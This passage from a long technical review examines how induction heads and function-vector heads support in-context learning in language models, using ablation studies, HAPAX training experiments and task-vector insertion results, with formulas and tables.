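Crosbie and Shutova also tested ordinary classification tasks, measuring the benefit of examples as accuracy with ten examples minus accuracy with none. This measure is a good test of the word "most" because it excludes what the model can do without examples. When Llama-3-8B had to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, disabling 1 per cent of its heads, chosen for induction, removed 63.8 per cent of the benefit, while disabling random heads removed 11.8 per cent. On a sentiment task the reduction was 113 per cent, which means the model did worse with examples than without them. Hate-speech detection showed no such gap between induction heads and random ones.

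*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that disabling the top induction head in Llama-3.1-8B had little effect on pattern detection, but disabling more than three effectively ended it.

In a further experiment, Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier in the prompt. In Llama-3-8B, this usually did nearly as much damage as disabling the heads. In InternLM2-20B, it usually did more damage than disabling them, perhaps because a blocked head has to attend to other tokens and then copies the wrong information.

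They take this as evidence that the heads work by induction. The result shows that what the heads attend to matters, but the blocked positions included the labels of earlier examples, which a head that collects information about the task would probably also need to read. We therefore can't tell from blocking whether a head copies a label or helps to represent the task.

### Separating the two kinds of head

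Yin and Steinhardt addressed this problem by scoring every head for both functions. They studied 12 models: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four GPT-2 models, and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

Written out, their induction score for a string of random tokens r₁ to r₅₀ and its repeat r′₁ to r′₅₀ is

induction score = Σᵢ a(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁)

Here a(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁) is the head's attention from the second copy of a token to the token after the first copy. The score is this attention averaged over 1,000 random strings and divided by the total attention, so it lies between 0 and 1.

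The function-vector score comes from the test that Todd and colleagues used, which restores a head's average output from correct prompts while the model reads a shuffled one:

function-vector score = P(y | shuffled prompt, head restored) − P(y | shuffled prompt)

In this formula, y is the right answer. If restoring one head raises the probability of "Yellow" from 0.05 to 0.12, the head scores 0.07 on that prompt. The researchers computed these scores on 26 tasks and tested the effects of ablation on 19 others, so that they didn't judge the heads on the tasks used to choose them. They used 100 prompts per task.

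The comparison still somewhat favours function-vector heads, because the function-vector score measures a head's effect on few-shot answers, while the induction score measures only where a head attends. Heads chosen for their effect on some few-shot tasks are more likely to affect others.

Induction heads and function-vector heads barely overlap. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2 per cent on both scores, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. But the two scores are correlated: function-vector heads typically have higher induction scores than 90 to 95 per cent of all heads, and induction heads rank about as high on the function-vector score.

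This correlation can mislead researchers who use only one score to choose which heads to disable. Suppose a researcher disables 20 heads with high induction scores and accuracy falls by 15 points. If the whole drop comes from two of those heads that also carry task information, the researcher will wrongly attribute it to copying.

Yin and Steinhardt first disabled the top 1 to 20 per cent of heads by induction score or by function-vector score, without correcting for overlap between the two sets. Disabling function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than disabling induction heads did, especially in larger models, but disabling induction heads still reduced it more than disabling random heads. The two effects converged as the number of disabled heads grew. They suspected that this was because the two sets increasingly overlapped.

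They then repeated the experiment, but when disabling induction heads, they skipped any that were also in the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads and disabled the next heads on the induction list instead. They likewise skipped the top induction heads when disabling function-vector heads.

In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads now reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads still reduced it a great deal, and the gap between the two effects grew with model size. The two kinds of head had similar effects only in the smallest model, which had 70 million parameters. Replacing a head's output with zeros or with another head's output led to the same conclusions.

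Excluding only the top 2 per cent does not fully separate the two types of head. Many of the disabled function-vector heads would still have scored higher on induction than most heads in the model, so some of the damage could come from lost induction. The small effect of disabling induction heads is harder to explain away, because the disabled induction heads still included some with fairly high function-vector scores, which should have made the effect larger.

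The two studies may also disagree partly because they tested different abilities. Yin and Steinhardt class 32 of their 45 tasks as abstractive, meaning that the answer doesn't appear in the prompt and so cannot be copied. In Crosbie and Shutova's experiments, the correct label was nearly always there to copy. Running the letter and word tasks with exclusion would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks and how much from the earlier study not separating the two kinds of head.

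### Why token-loss difference gives another answer

Yin and Steinhardt also measured token-loss difference on 10,000 texts, again with exclusion. In models with at least 345 million parameters, disabling induction heads reduced this difference more than disabling function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models got larger. Few-shot accuracy showed the reverse pattern.

The subtraction in the measure explains how this can happen. When an ablation raises the loss at both positions, the change in the measure is

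change in token-loss difference = rise at the 50th token − rise at the 500th token

If disabling some heads raises the loss by 0.2 nats at both the 50th and 500th tokens, the model becomes much worse, but the measure does not change because the difference between the two losses stays the same. If disabling other heads raises the loss by 0.05 nats at the 50th token and 0.15 at the 500th, the measure falls by 0.10, a quarter of its usual value of 0.4. The second ablation therefore looks far more damaging by this measure, even though it harms the model's predictions less at both positions.

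Induction heads fit the second case. A name or phrase is more likely to have occurred before as the text gets longer, so copying becomes more useful further into a document. Information about the kind of text or task may already be available by the 50th token, and losing it would then raise the loss at both positions.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, from October 2026, provides evidence for this explanation. It compares a standard 36-layer model with 3 billion parameters to two variants. The "grown" variant started training with four layers and repeatedly duplicated a block of them until it had 36. The "looped" variant ran one block of eight layers twice in every pass. All three trained on the same 100 billion tokens.

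The researchers followed the exclusion method described above. In all three models, disabling function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than disabling induction heads did, while disabling induction heads reduced token-loss difference more. This replication is valuable because the researchers fixed the method in advance and used new models, whereas Yin and Steinhardt introduced exclusion only after seeing their first results.

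When the researchers disabled 9 per cent of heads and measured the loss at each position, the damage from losing function-vector heads soon levelled off, while the damage from losing induction heads kept growing with position. In the grown and looped models, losing induction heads eventually did more damage. In the standard model, the conclusion depended on the measure used. Function-vector heads remained more important for predicting later tokens, but induction heads had the larger effect on token-loss difference, which is the difference between two losses.

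The balance also depended on how the model's layers were produced. When the researchers disabled larger shares of induction heads, the grown and looped models lost more than the standard one on both measures. In the grown model, ten of the 12 strongest induction heads came from two heads in the original four layers, which were copied when the layers were duplicated. Someone who knew only the final number of layers would not have expected the models to differ. However, the researchers trained each model only once, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

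In Yin and Steinhardt's smallest models, disabling either kind of head affected token-loss difference no more than disabling random heads, whereas Olsson and colleagues had found their strongest effects in the smallest models. The discrepancy may arise because Yin and Steinhardt's exclusion procedure spares heads that do both jobs. The two groups also used different models and ablation methods.

### When the answer must be copied from the right place

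Models can need induction heads for more than simple repetition. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, built sequences from chunks that contain the same tokens in different orders, such as "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a". In the second chunk a follows c, but in the third b follows c, so a head that attends equally to everything that has followed c will often be wrong. In a harder version, the chunks also occurred in a few fixed orders.

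When all the induction heads in three Qwen2.5 models were disabled by setting their outputs to zero, the performance of the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. The 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Disabling the same number of other heads had little effect. For this kind of task, the original prediction holds well beyond toy models and for a pattern more complicated than "A B ... A". The sequences consisted of random tokens, though, so the right answer was always somewhere in the prompt.

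Another of their ablations contradicted the simple two-head account. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, they disabled a previous-token head. If the induction head in the next layer depended on it as in the "Mrs Dursley" example, the induction head should no longer have been able to distinguish successors from other tokens. It still attended mostly to successors, but it could barely distinguish those in the right chunk from the rest. Presumably, other heads still supplied the identity of the previous token, and the disabled head also carried information about the wider context. A forecast based on the circuit in a two-layer model would have been wrong.

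Some heads combine features of copying heads and task heads, so they do not fit a strict division between the two. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies prompts in which every sum is one too high, such as "1+1=3". With 16 examples, the model followed this rule 86 per cent of the time. The researchers had traced the behaviour to six heads that are organised like an induction circuit but pass on the operation "add one" instead of a token. Disabling all six reduced the model's score on the altered sums to zero, and it went back to ordinary addition with 100 per cent accuracy. The result is unusually clean because the model lost the rule it had learned from the prompt but kept its ability to add.

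### What else the comparison can miss

The studies described so far compare heads with other heads, but MLP layers can matter as much. *Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) tested eight small models on a synthetic copying task. Disabling the strongest induction head had a clear effect in some models and a weak one in the GPT-2 family. Disabling the MLP block in the same layer often did as much damage or more. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, the measure of in-context learning fell by 2.16 without the MLP block and by 1.41 without the head.

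This doesn't make the MLP block the better explanation of copying. In that model, the block has roughly 16 times as many weights as a single head, and disabling it probably harms many other computations. But a large drop after disabling one component doesn't mean that most of the ability is located there. Several components may each be necessary, so the drops from disabling them separately can add up to more than the whole ability.

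Conversely, a small drop does not show that a group of heads does little. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) examined heads that respond to the labels of the examples in three Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt gave four pairs of digits, labelled according to a hidden rule, such as "A" if the digits add up to more than 7. Some heads, which Wang calls writers, supported the correct label, while others, called cancellers, worked against it.

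Wang identified the writers and cancellers by testing heads individually, then predicted how whole groups would behave on 500 new prompts. Setting the cancellers' outputs to zero raised accuracy in all six combinations of model and task family, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In one case, disabling the writers lowered the log-probability advantage of the correct label by 0.25 nats and disabling the cancellers raised it by 0.29. Disabling both left it almost unchanged, so testing only the whole group would have made these heads look irrelevant.

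This advance prediction was successful but modest. The models were right only 55 to 61 per cent of the time to begin with, and the prediction gave only the direction of the effect. It also came from measurements of the same heads on similar prompts, not from an account of how the heads work. When Wang replaced the writers' outputs with averages instead of zeros, accuracy on one of the two task families rose, although the average advantage of the correct label still fell. The heads' roles also changed between tasks, and one group of cancellers supported correct answers when the task was to produce antonyms.

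These results are a reason for some caution about the finding that disabling induction heads affects few-shot accuracy no more than disabling random heads. Disabling a group of heads could in principle have no net effect because some of them help and others hurt, and other components can partly make up for a disabled head. But both problems also apply to function-vector heads, and disabling those still had a large effect.

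### Which form of the prediction survived

The broad prediction that disabling induction heads removes most in-context learning at every scale fails for few-shot accuracy in models above a billion parameters. This doesn't strictly refute Olsson and colleagues, whose claim was about token-loss difference. On that measure, induction heads matter more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models, though their advantage shrinks as models grow. This comparison doesn't show that induction heads account for most in-context learning. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still limited its causal claim from ablations to the small attention-only model.

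A narrower prediction has a much better record: disabling induction heads will do far more damage than disabling random heads when the model has to find the answer earlier in the prompt and copy it. This held for repeated random tokens, hierarchical sequences and most of the tasks with arbitrary labels, in models with up to 20 billion parameters. Function-vector heads are a better guide to the effects of ablation on abstractive tasks, so the first step in forecasting a result is to check whether the answer is in the prompt.

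Evidence is scarce for larger models. Crosbie and Shutova describe earlier work by Bansal and colleagues on OPT-66B, a 66-billion-parameter model. Removing up to 70 per cent of its attention heads reduced performance only slightly on a range of tasks, and the heads that mattered for performance overlapped somewhat with those that scored high on induction. The work did not test the effect of disabling the induction heads themselves.

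Even the narrower prediction does not include the size of the damage. On the same letter task, disabling 3 per cent of heads lowered one model's score by 40 points and the other's by 16. The account of matching and copying gave forecasters no basis for predicting which drop to expect.

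## Training a model without the incentive to copy

Disabling a head in a finished model shows whether the model uses that head now, but not whether it needed the head while it was learning. The model may have needed the head early in training and stopped using it later. It may also depend on a head that training would have replaced if the head had been missing from the start. Researchers have to interfere with training itself to settle either question.

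### The stepping-stone conjecture

Induction heads are a plausible case of scaffolding. Yin and Steinhardt scored the heads of seven Pythia models at eight points in training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, after about 2 billion tokens. Their scores rose sharply and then levelled off or fell slightly. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000, after about 34 billion tokens, and strengthened gradually until the end. Many of them at first had induction scores as high as those of specialised induction heads, but these fell as their function-vector scores rose, and no head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head.

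From this, Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction heads give the model a simple first way of using its context, and that the more effective function-vector heads develop out of them. Another explanation they consider is that function-vector heads combine induction with something else, and their induction scores fall because their attention is spread over more functions. But disabling function-vector heads with low induction scores still does great damage, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Their own conjecture doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never scored high on induction. They call it speculation and suggest testing it by removing induction heads during training.

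If function-vector heads have to grow out of induction heads, as the stronger version of the conjecture holds, a model that never becomes good at copying should develop few or weak function-vector heads and do badly on abstractive tasks. If induction only speeds up the process, the same abilities should develop late. Neither version predicts the size of the effect, but the test could show either to be wrong, and the conjecture was published before anyone had reported the result.

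### Skipping the tokens that copying predicts

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, trained a one-billion-parameter model on ordinary text but left some tokens out of the loss. Their method is called HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, a term for a word that occurs only once in a text. It skips a token if that token and the one before it have already occurred as a pair in the same context. The model still reads the skipped tokens, but its predictions for them don't count toward the loss.

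Here is an example with one token per word and the skipped tokens in bold:

the old cat saw the **old** dog and the **old cat** slept

"The old" has occurred before, so the later instances of "old" don't count, and neither does the second "cat". "Dog" does count, because "old dog" is new. An induction head would have wrongly predicted "cat" there. The rule removes every case in which copying gives the right answer and keeps the cases in which it gives a wrong one. HAPAX therefore penalises copying as well as withholding the reward for it, and this penalty matters for the results.

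The rule skipped 31.7 per cent of 41.7 billion tokens. For comparison, Şahin and colleagues trained a normal model on the same text with the same settings.

The HAPAX model copied less than the normal model. When the researchers repeated strings of 25 random tokens and checked whether each model could supply the last token of the repeat, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66 per cent lower. It picked out the first of three listed words 19.1 per cent of the time, compared with 94.9 per cent for the normal model. In the normal model, 12 of the 128 heads scored above 80 per cent on induction at some point, but only one did in the HAPAX model.

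HAPAX leaves the model fewer tokens to learn from, so the researchers also ran a control that skipped the same share of tokens at random. After 5,000 steps, the control's loss on held-out text was 2.70, compared with 2.67 for the normal model and 3.76 for the HAPAX model. The choice of tokens therefore explains nearly all of the gap in loss between HAPAX and normal training. Because the control stopped at 5,000 steps, it can't show how random skipping would have affected few-shot accuracy by the end of training.

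Before settling on this design, Şahin and colleagues tried to suppress induction heads directly. They added a penalty for attending to the positions these heads attend to, expecting copying to disappear along with the attention pattern. When they computed the penalty on random strings, the model kept both the pattern and the copying in natural text. When they computed it on the training text, the pattern weakened, but the model learned to attend one position away and copy from there. In a smaller model, they reset the weights of any head whose induction score passed a threshold, and ended up with three times as many induction heads as usual. The forecast based on the known circuit failed because that circuit is not the only way to copy, and training produces another as long as copying lowers the loss.

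Changing the incentive is more reliable. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, did this with a three-million-parameter language model. They first estimated how each part of the model would respond if a given token counted slightly more in training:

change in the model's parts = χ × change in the weights on tokens

Inverting χ, the matrix of estimated responses, gives the token weights that should produce a desired change. One pattern in the matrix linked the induction circuit to tokens that continue a repeated sequence. As the method predicted, giving these tokens more weight made the circuit form earlier, and giving them less delayed or prevented it.

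### Accuracy on abstractive tasks

Şahin and colleagues compared the HAPAX and normal models on 34 abstractive tasks, with five examples in each prompt. The answer to such a task can still turn up among the examples by chance. One task asks which instrument a musician plays, for example, and has only four possible answers. The researchers therefore ran every task a second time with the target answer kept out of the examples. These are the average accuracies in per cent:

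| Tasks | Normal | HAPAX | Normal, target kept out | HAPAX, target kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules about letters (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation of words (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Classifying whole passages (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All (34) | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

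Overall, the HAPAX model scored about one point below the normal model in the ordinary test. The whole deficit comes from the three tasks with whole passages. On the other 31 tasks, the HAPAX model averaged 20.4 per cent and the normal model 18.8. This would be unexpected if abstractive learning had to be built on copying.

The HAPAX model's performance does collapse on whole passages, however. In judging whether a review was positive or negative, it scored 17.4 per cent, far worse than guessing between the two labels. The penalty on copying probably explains this. HAPAX never rewards the model for predicting a label that has already followed the answer marker in an earlier example, so the model learns to avoid labels it has already seen.

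The same habit of avoiding repetition inflates the HAPAX model's score when the target is kept out of the examples. In a task with two labels, every example then shows the wrong label, so avoiding it is nearly enough to be right. A larger HAPAX model scored 86.7 per cent on sentiment under these conditions but 28.8 per cent in the ordinary test. Copying labels also hurts the normal model here, so the HAPAX model's lead of 22.1 to 15.1 is weak evidence that it is better at working out a task.

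The fairest comparison is on tasks with so many possible answers that keeping the target out of the examples makes almost no difference. The HAPAX model did better at these, including translation and naming capitals (42.3 per cent against 29.6 in the ordinary test). Some of its lead may still come from being less prone to repeat an answer from the examples, so it is safer to conclude that the model did no worse than that suppressing copying helps.

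A stricter variant, which also skips pairs that merely resemble an earlier pair, gives the conjecture more support. Resemblance is judged by how similar the model's encodings of the tokens are. This removed 52.5 per cent of tokens from the loss and cut random repetition by 89 per cent. Average abstractive accuracy fell to 10.9 per cent, or 12.8 with the target kept out. But the similarity threshold was deliberately loose, so it also removed much training signal unrelated to copying. Translation improved to 7.9 per cent, perhaps because words in different languages rarely counted as similar and so stayed in the loss. A control that skipped 52.5 per cent of tokens at random would help to show whether average accuracy fell because the model had less incentive to copy or because it had less training signal overall.

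The main result also held in a model with 2.8 billion parameters. When trained with HAPAX, it averaged 25.2 per cent in the ordinary test, compared with 23.0 when trained normally. It was still well behind on whole passages, at 23.2 per cent against 41.2.

### Function-vector heads and token-loss difference

The conjecture is about heads as well as accuracy, and function-vector heads did develop under HAPAX. Disabling them damaged abstractive tasks more than disabling the heads with the highest induction scores. In two further pairs of training runs, accuracy with the target kept out of the context stayed below 3 per cent until step 3,000 in both the normal and the HAPAX models, then rose in both together. This lack of delay counts against the weaker version of the conjecture, in which induction only speeds up learning.

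Part of the induction circuit remained useful. Disabling the two strongest previous-token heads reduced the normal model's accuracy almost to zero. The HAPAX model's accuracy fell more gradually as more of these heads were disabled, which suggests that its computation was spread across more heads.

Token-loss difference behaved differently from few-shot accuracy. In the further runs, it reached 0.45 nats in the normal models by step 1,600 and then settled at 0.42. In the HAPAX models it stayed near zero and later turned negative, meaning they predicted the 500th token worse than the 50th. Later tokens are more likely to complete a repeated pair, and HAPAX never trains a model to predict tokens that do. When the researchers used only texts in which neither the 50th nor the 500th token completed a repeated pair, the two kinds of model scored about the same, and the normal model's sudden jump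 disappeared.

This result agrees with the 2022 hypothesis on the measure the hypothesis was about. But it is weak evidence for induction heads in particular, because HAPAX withholds training on the tokens that produce the difference, which would have weakened any other mechanism for predicting them too.

### Weaker heads and approximate matching

Defenders of the stepping-stone conjecture can reply that HAPAX weakened induction heads without eliminating them. The HAPAX model kept about a third of the normal accuracy on random repetition, and weak induction heads may be enough to serve as a stepping stone. But six of the ten heads that attended most like induction heads lowered the probability of the token they attended to, compared with two of ten in the normal model.

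The induction score measures only attention, so a head that finds the right token and then suppresses it still counts as an induction head. Function-vector heads may develop from this matching rather than from copying. Şahin and colleagues found that matching can arise without any reward for copying. They took the output of a layer with previous-token heads from a partly trained normal model and inserted it into an untrained one. The highest induction score among the later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122, although their weights were still random. Tracing each function-vector head in a HAPAX model back through training would show whether it began as a matching head.

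Another reply is that the 2022 hypothesis explicitly included approximate matching. HAPAX skips only exact pairs, so training still fully rewards a head that matches a French word to its English equivalent. The experiment therefore can't refute the claim that *some* form of matching underlies most in-context learning. But Olsson and colleagues argued that the same heads copy literally and match approximately. The HAPAX models had few heads that copy literally, yet they still learned abstractive tasks. They also developed about as many "concept" heads, which copy whole words by meaning, as normally trained models did. Earlier work had found these heads to be largely separate from ordinary induction heads. If approximate matching does underlie most in-context learning, it doesn't seem to depend on the heads that copy literally.

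Low accuracy limits all these comparisons. An average of 20 per cent includes many tasks that neither model could really do, such as antonyms, where the normal model scored 0.7 per cent and HAPAX 2.2. Scores this low are weak evidence that an ability survived, because the normal model had little of it to begin with. The main results also come from one random seed, and the two further seeds used different hardware and numerical precision. Training stopped after 19,900 steps, which is 14 per cent of a full Pythia run and not long after function-vector heads appear in Pythia. Induction could still matter for how those heads develop later, or for harder tasks that only larger models can learn.

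The claim that strong copying heads have to come first fails at these sizes. Models may still build function-vector heads out of induction heads when they have them, as the training curves suggest, and develop them another way when they don't. Şahin and colleagues called inductive copying "not essential" for learning abstractive tasks in the 2025 version of their paper. In the 2026 revision, *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, they conclude more cautiously that the developmental link is weaker than researchers had supposed.

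### Rewarding copying instead

If few-shot learning develops from induction heads and a shortage of them limits it, encouraging them should improve it. Sabry and Belz tested this in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025), using models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters. They mixed snippets into ordinary training text, each made of 20 random tokens followed by a repeat of the same 20. Some models saw the repeat in the original order, some saw it reversed, and some saw an even mix. At the start of training, a snippet preceded about half of the texts, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. All models of the same size were trained with the same amount of computation.

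The snippets reliably increased induction activity but not few-shot performance. On 14 standard benchmarks, the best billion-parameter model trained with snippets, which received both kinds, averaged 24.3 per cent, compared with 24.2 for the model trained only on natural text. On simple tasks like those used to study function vectors, the natural-text model did best at that size. The snippets replaced some natural text in training, which may have hidden a small benefit.

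Sabry and Belz then disabled the top 2 per cent of induction heads in each layer. This hurt few-shot performance more than disabling random heads did, and the relative loss was largest in the models trained only on natural text. The models trained with the snippets showed more induction activity but depended less on their strongest induction heads.

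## Moving task information between prompts with function vectors

Ablation shows that models need their function-vector heads for many few-shot tasks, but not what those heads carry. If they carry the task, inserting their output into a prompt without examples should make the model perform it. Researchers have confirmed this prediction repeatedly since 2023. It has been much harder to predict which tasks a vector can convey and in which models it will work.

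### Taking a vector from one prompt to another

Hendel and colleagues moved a task between prompts by copying the residual stream at one intermediate layer from the last arrow of a few-shot prompt to the arrow of a new prompt. They ended the few-shot prompt with a dummy query, such as "Plum →", to separate the task from any particular query. The new prompt contained only the real query and an arrow, so any information about the examples had to come from the copied vector.

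The experiments covered 18 tasks with one-token answers and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The layer was chosen using separate development data. The procedure kept about 80 to 90 per cent of ordinary few-shot accuracy. The same short prompts without the vector reached only 10 to 20 per cent.

Hendel and colleagues also tested vectors that conflicted with the examples in the prompt. In one test, the examples called for the last item of a list, while the inserted vector came from prompts that called for the first. The model gave the first item 78 per cent of the time. When the examples showed the past tense and the vector came from prompts showing the "-ing" form, the model followed the vector 95 per cent of the time. It could have followed the examples instead, because it was still able to attend to them.

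Todd and colleagues chose their heads by the effect on prompts with shuffled answers, so prompts with no examples are a more independent test of the function vector. On these prompts, adding the vector raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent for GPT-J and from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. These figures cover only queries that the model had answered correctly with ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector transfers. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. Adding the antonym vector raised the rate at which GPT-J continued "When I think of x, I usually" with the opposite of x from 0 to 61 per cent. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extends the extraction procedure from solved examples to task prompts of any kind.

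Todd and colleagues then tested whether function vectors can be added and subtracted like the operations they stand for. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", a model might copy the first item, copy the last, or name the capital of the first. If the parts of these tasks combine freely, a vector for naming the capital of the *last* country should be

last capital = last copy + first capital − first copy

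In GPT-J, this sum gave the right capital 60 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a vector extracted directly from examples of the task and 32 per cent for ordinary prompting with ten examples. The sum translated the last word into French correctly only 6 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for ordinary prompting. Across eight such tasks, the sum did better than the directly extracted vector on seven and ordinary prompting on three. The idea of adding vectors led to new tests, but offered no way to predict which sums would work.

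### Why one blended example cannot swap two things

In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used theory to identify tasks that an inserted vector should be unable to convey. They conjecture that the vector acts like a single solved example that blends all the examples in the original prompt. Their argument builds on the account that in-context learning works by gradient descent, with attention fitting a linear model to the examples.

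When inputs and outputs are both vectors, one step of gradient descent from zero gives a matrix

W = η Σ yᵢ xᵢᵀ

where η is the learning rate and each term yᵢxᵢᵀ turns a query q into yᵢ multiplied by the number xᵢ·q. A prompt with many examples contributes many terms. A blended example has one input, a = Σ βᵢxᵢ, and one output, b = Σ βᵢyᵢ, where the β's are the blending weights. It contributes a single term:

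W = η b aᵀ, so that Wq = η (a·q) b

Whatever the query is, the prediction is some multiple of b. A matrix with this property is called rank-one.

Suppose a rank-one matrix W turns x into y and y back into x, where neither is zero. Every output of W is a multiple of a single vector b, so y = cx for some number c. Applying W to both sides gives x = cy = c²x, so c² = 1 and y is either x or −x. Both cases are possible. The matrix xxᵀ/|x|² leaves x unchanged, and its negative turns x into −x and back.

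Two-dimensional vectors are enough to show what failure should look like. Let the vector for a lower-case letter be (1, 0) and the vector for its capital (0, 1), with η = 1. Two separate examples, one for each direction, add up to a matrix that swaps the two vectors exactly. If the examples are first added together, the single blended example has input (1, 1) and output (1, 1). Its matrix turns both (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (1, 1), which is equally close to the lower-case and capital vectors. A model working this way would produce the right letter, but in the right case only about half the time.

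### The test on Llama-7B

Dong and colleagues built tasks that run in both directions at once. For example, the right answer to "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →" is "d". They compared ordinary ten-example prompting with Hendel and colleagues' method in Llama-7B. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Task | Vector, one direction | Vector, reverse | Examples, both directions mixed | Vector, both directions mixed |
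|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case and capitals | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| English and French | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| English and Italian | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| English and Spanish | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| "Go" and "going" | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| "Go" and "went" | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| "Go" and "gone" | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Singular and plural | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
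| Copying a letter | – | – | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Antonyms | – | – | 0.83 | 0.73 |

The clearest result comes from the mixed letter-case task. The model did it perfectly when given examples but little better than chance when given the function vector, and its typical error with the vector was the right letter in the wrong case. This counts as an advance prediction because nobody had reported the limitation before, and there would be little reason to build such tasks without the theory. The theory also comes close to predicting the score, since a tie between the two cases implies about one half.

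The other seven swaps are weaker evidence because accuracy with ordinary prompting fell too. With examples, Llama-7B turned "go" into "went" with an accuracy of 0.98 and "went" into "go" with 0.99, but its accuracy was only 0.52 when the two directions were mixed. A vector can hardly convey a task that the model has not worked out from the examples. A fairer measure is the share of the examples' accuracy that the vector kept, which was between 51 and 67 per cent for all eight swaps, 98 per cent for copying and 88 per cent for antonyms. When the tasks ran in a single direction, the share was at least 84 per cent for all but one. The pattern therefore agrees with the prediction, although letter case is the only swap that ordinary prompting handled without loss.

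### How far the argument reaches

Taken literally, the rank-one argument implies that every prediction is a multiple of b, so one vector could not turn both "c" into "C" and "d" into "D" unless the model represented all capitals along a single line. Yet the vector scored 0.91 on that task. The exception for copying has the same problem, because the matrix that copies one letter does not copy the other 25. Llama-7B therefore cannot literally be applying a rank-one matrix to letters.

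A looser reading fits better. The rest of the network may represent which letter is in the query, while the vector supplies the same direction of change, such as "towards capitals", for every query. This reading would explain the failure on mixed tasks, but it no longer follows from the theorem.

One can also reach the same forecast without any linear theory. Hendel and colleagues' method takes the vector from the arrow after one dummy query. If that query is a lower-case letter, the residual stream at the arrow may simply encode "make this a capital", which is right for only half of the new queries. Varying the case of the dummy query would test this explanation, because if it is right, the case should determine which half of the answers is correct.

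Dong and colleagues found other evidence for blending when they altered the examples one at a time. Later examples changed the vector more than earlier ones, roughly in line with the weights their theory predicts. But an inserted vector is often much more useful than one ordinary example. On tasks such as plurals and past tenses, Llama-13B scored 85 per cent with an inserted vector and 56 per cent with a single example. This doesn't refute the conjecture, because a blend of several examples could well be more informative than any one of them, but it does make "acts like one example" a rather loose description.

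The theory also suggests a remedy. Two blended examples can produce a rank-two matrix, which is enough to swap two vectors, so Dong and colleagues inserted a different vector at every arrow of a prompt that also contained ordinary examples. Compared with inserting a vector at the last arrow only, this raised Llama-13B's average on mixed tasks from 60.4 to 61.8 per cent with one ordinary example and from 70.4 to 72.5 per cent with four. These gains are in the predicted direction but are about as large as the variation between repeated trials, and a second vector should have helped far more if rank were the main obstacle.

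### Are antonyms really an exception?

Dong and colleagues treat copying as the case y = x and antonyms as the case y = −x. Copying plainly fits. For antonyms to fit, the model would have to represent "happy" and "sad" by vectors that point in opposite directions, and the theorem doesn't show that it does. Both words are adjectives that describe moods and appear in similar sentences. If the model stores any of this in their vectors, those shared parts would have to change sign too. Measuring the angle between the vectors of such pairs, at the layer where the function vector is inserted, would show how close to opposite they are.

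Todd and colleagues had already used antonyms to argue a different point, that function vectors do more than shift a word's vector by a fixed amount. If adding a fixed vector v to the vector for "big" gave the vector for "small", then adding v to "small" would have to give "big" again for the shift to work in both directions. That would make 2v = 0, so the two words would have the same vector. No fixed shift can therefore produce antonyms in both directions, yet the function vector does. They also found that function vectors have strong effects in early and middle layers and almost none in late ones. They conclude that the vector triggers a nonlinear computation in later layers. If so, a limit on linear maps need not apply to that computation.

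On this view, antonyms may still work because "give the opposite" is a single operation that applies in both directions, and the model has often seen it in ordinary text. The model has probably had much less practice translating both French to English and English to French within the same list. A "name the spouse" task would help separate the two explanations, because it also works in both directions but there is no reason for a husband's vector to be the negative of his wife's. If both examples and an inserted vector can convey that task, this would be evidence against the rank-one argument.

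### Forecasts registered before the experiment

For *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026), an independent researcher, made numerical predictions before running any model, which most researchers in this field do not do. The predictions gave a range of accuracies on each of 12 tasks for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. Nadaf then tested six models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B.

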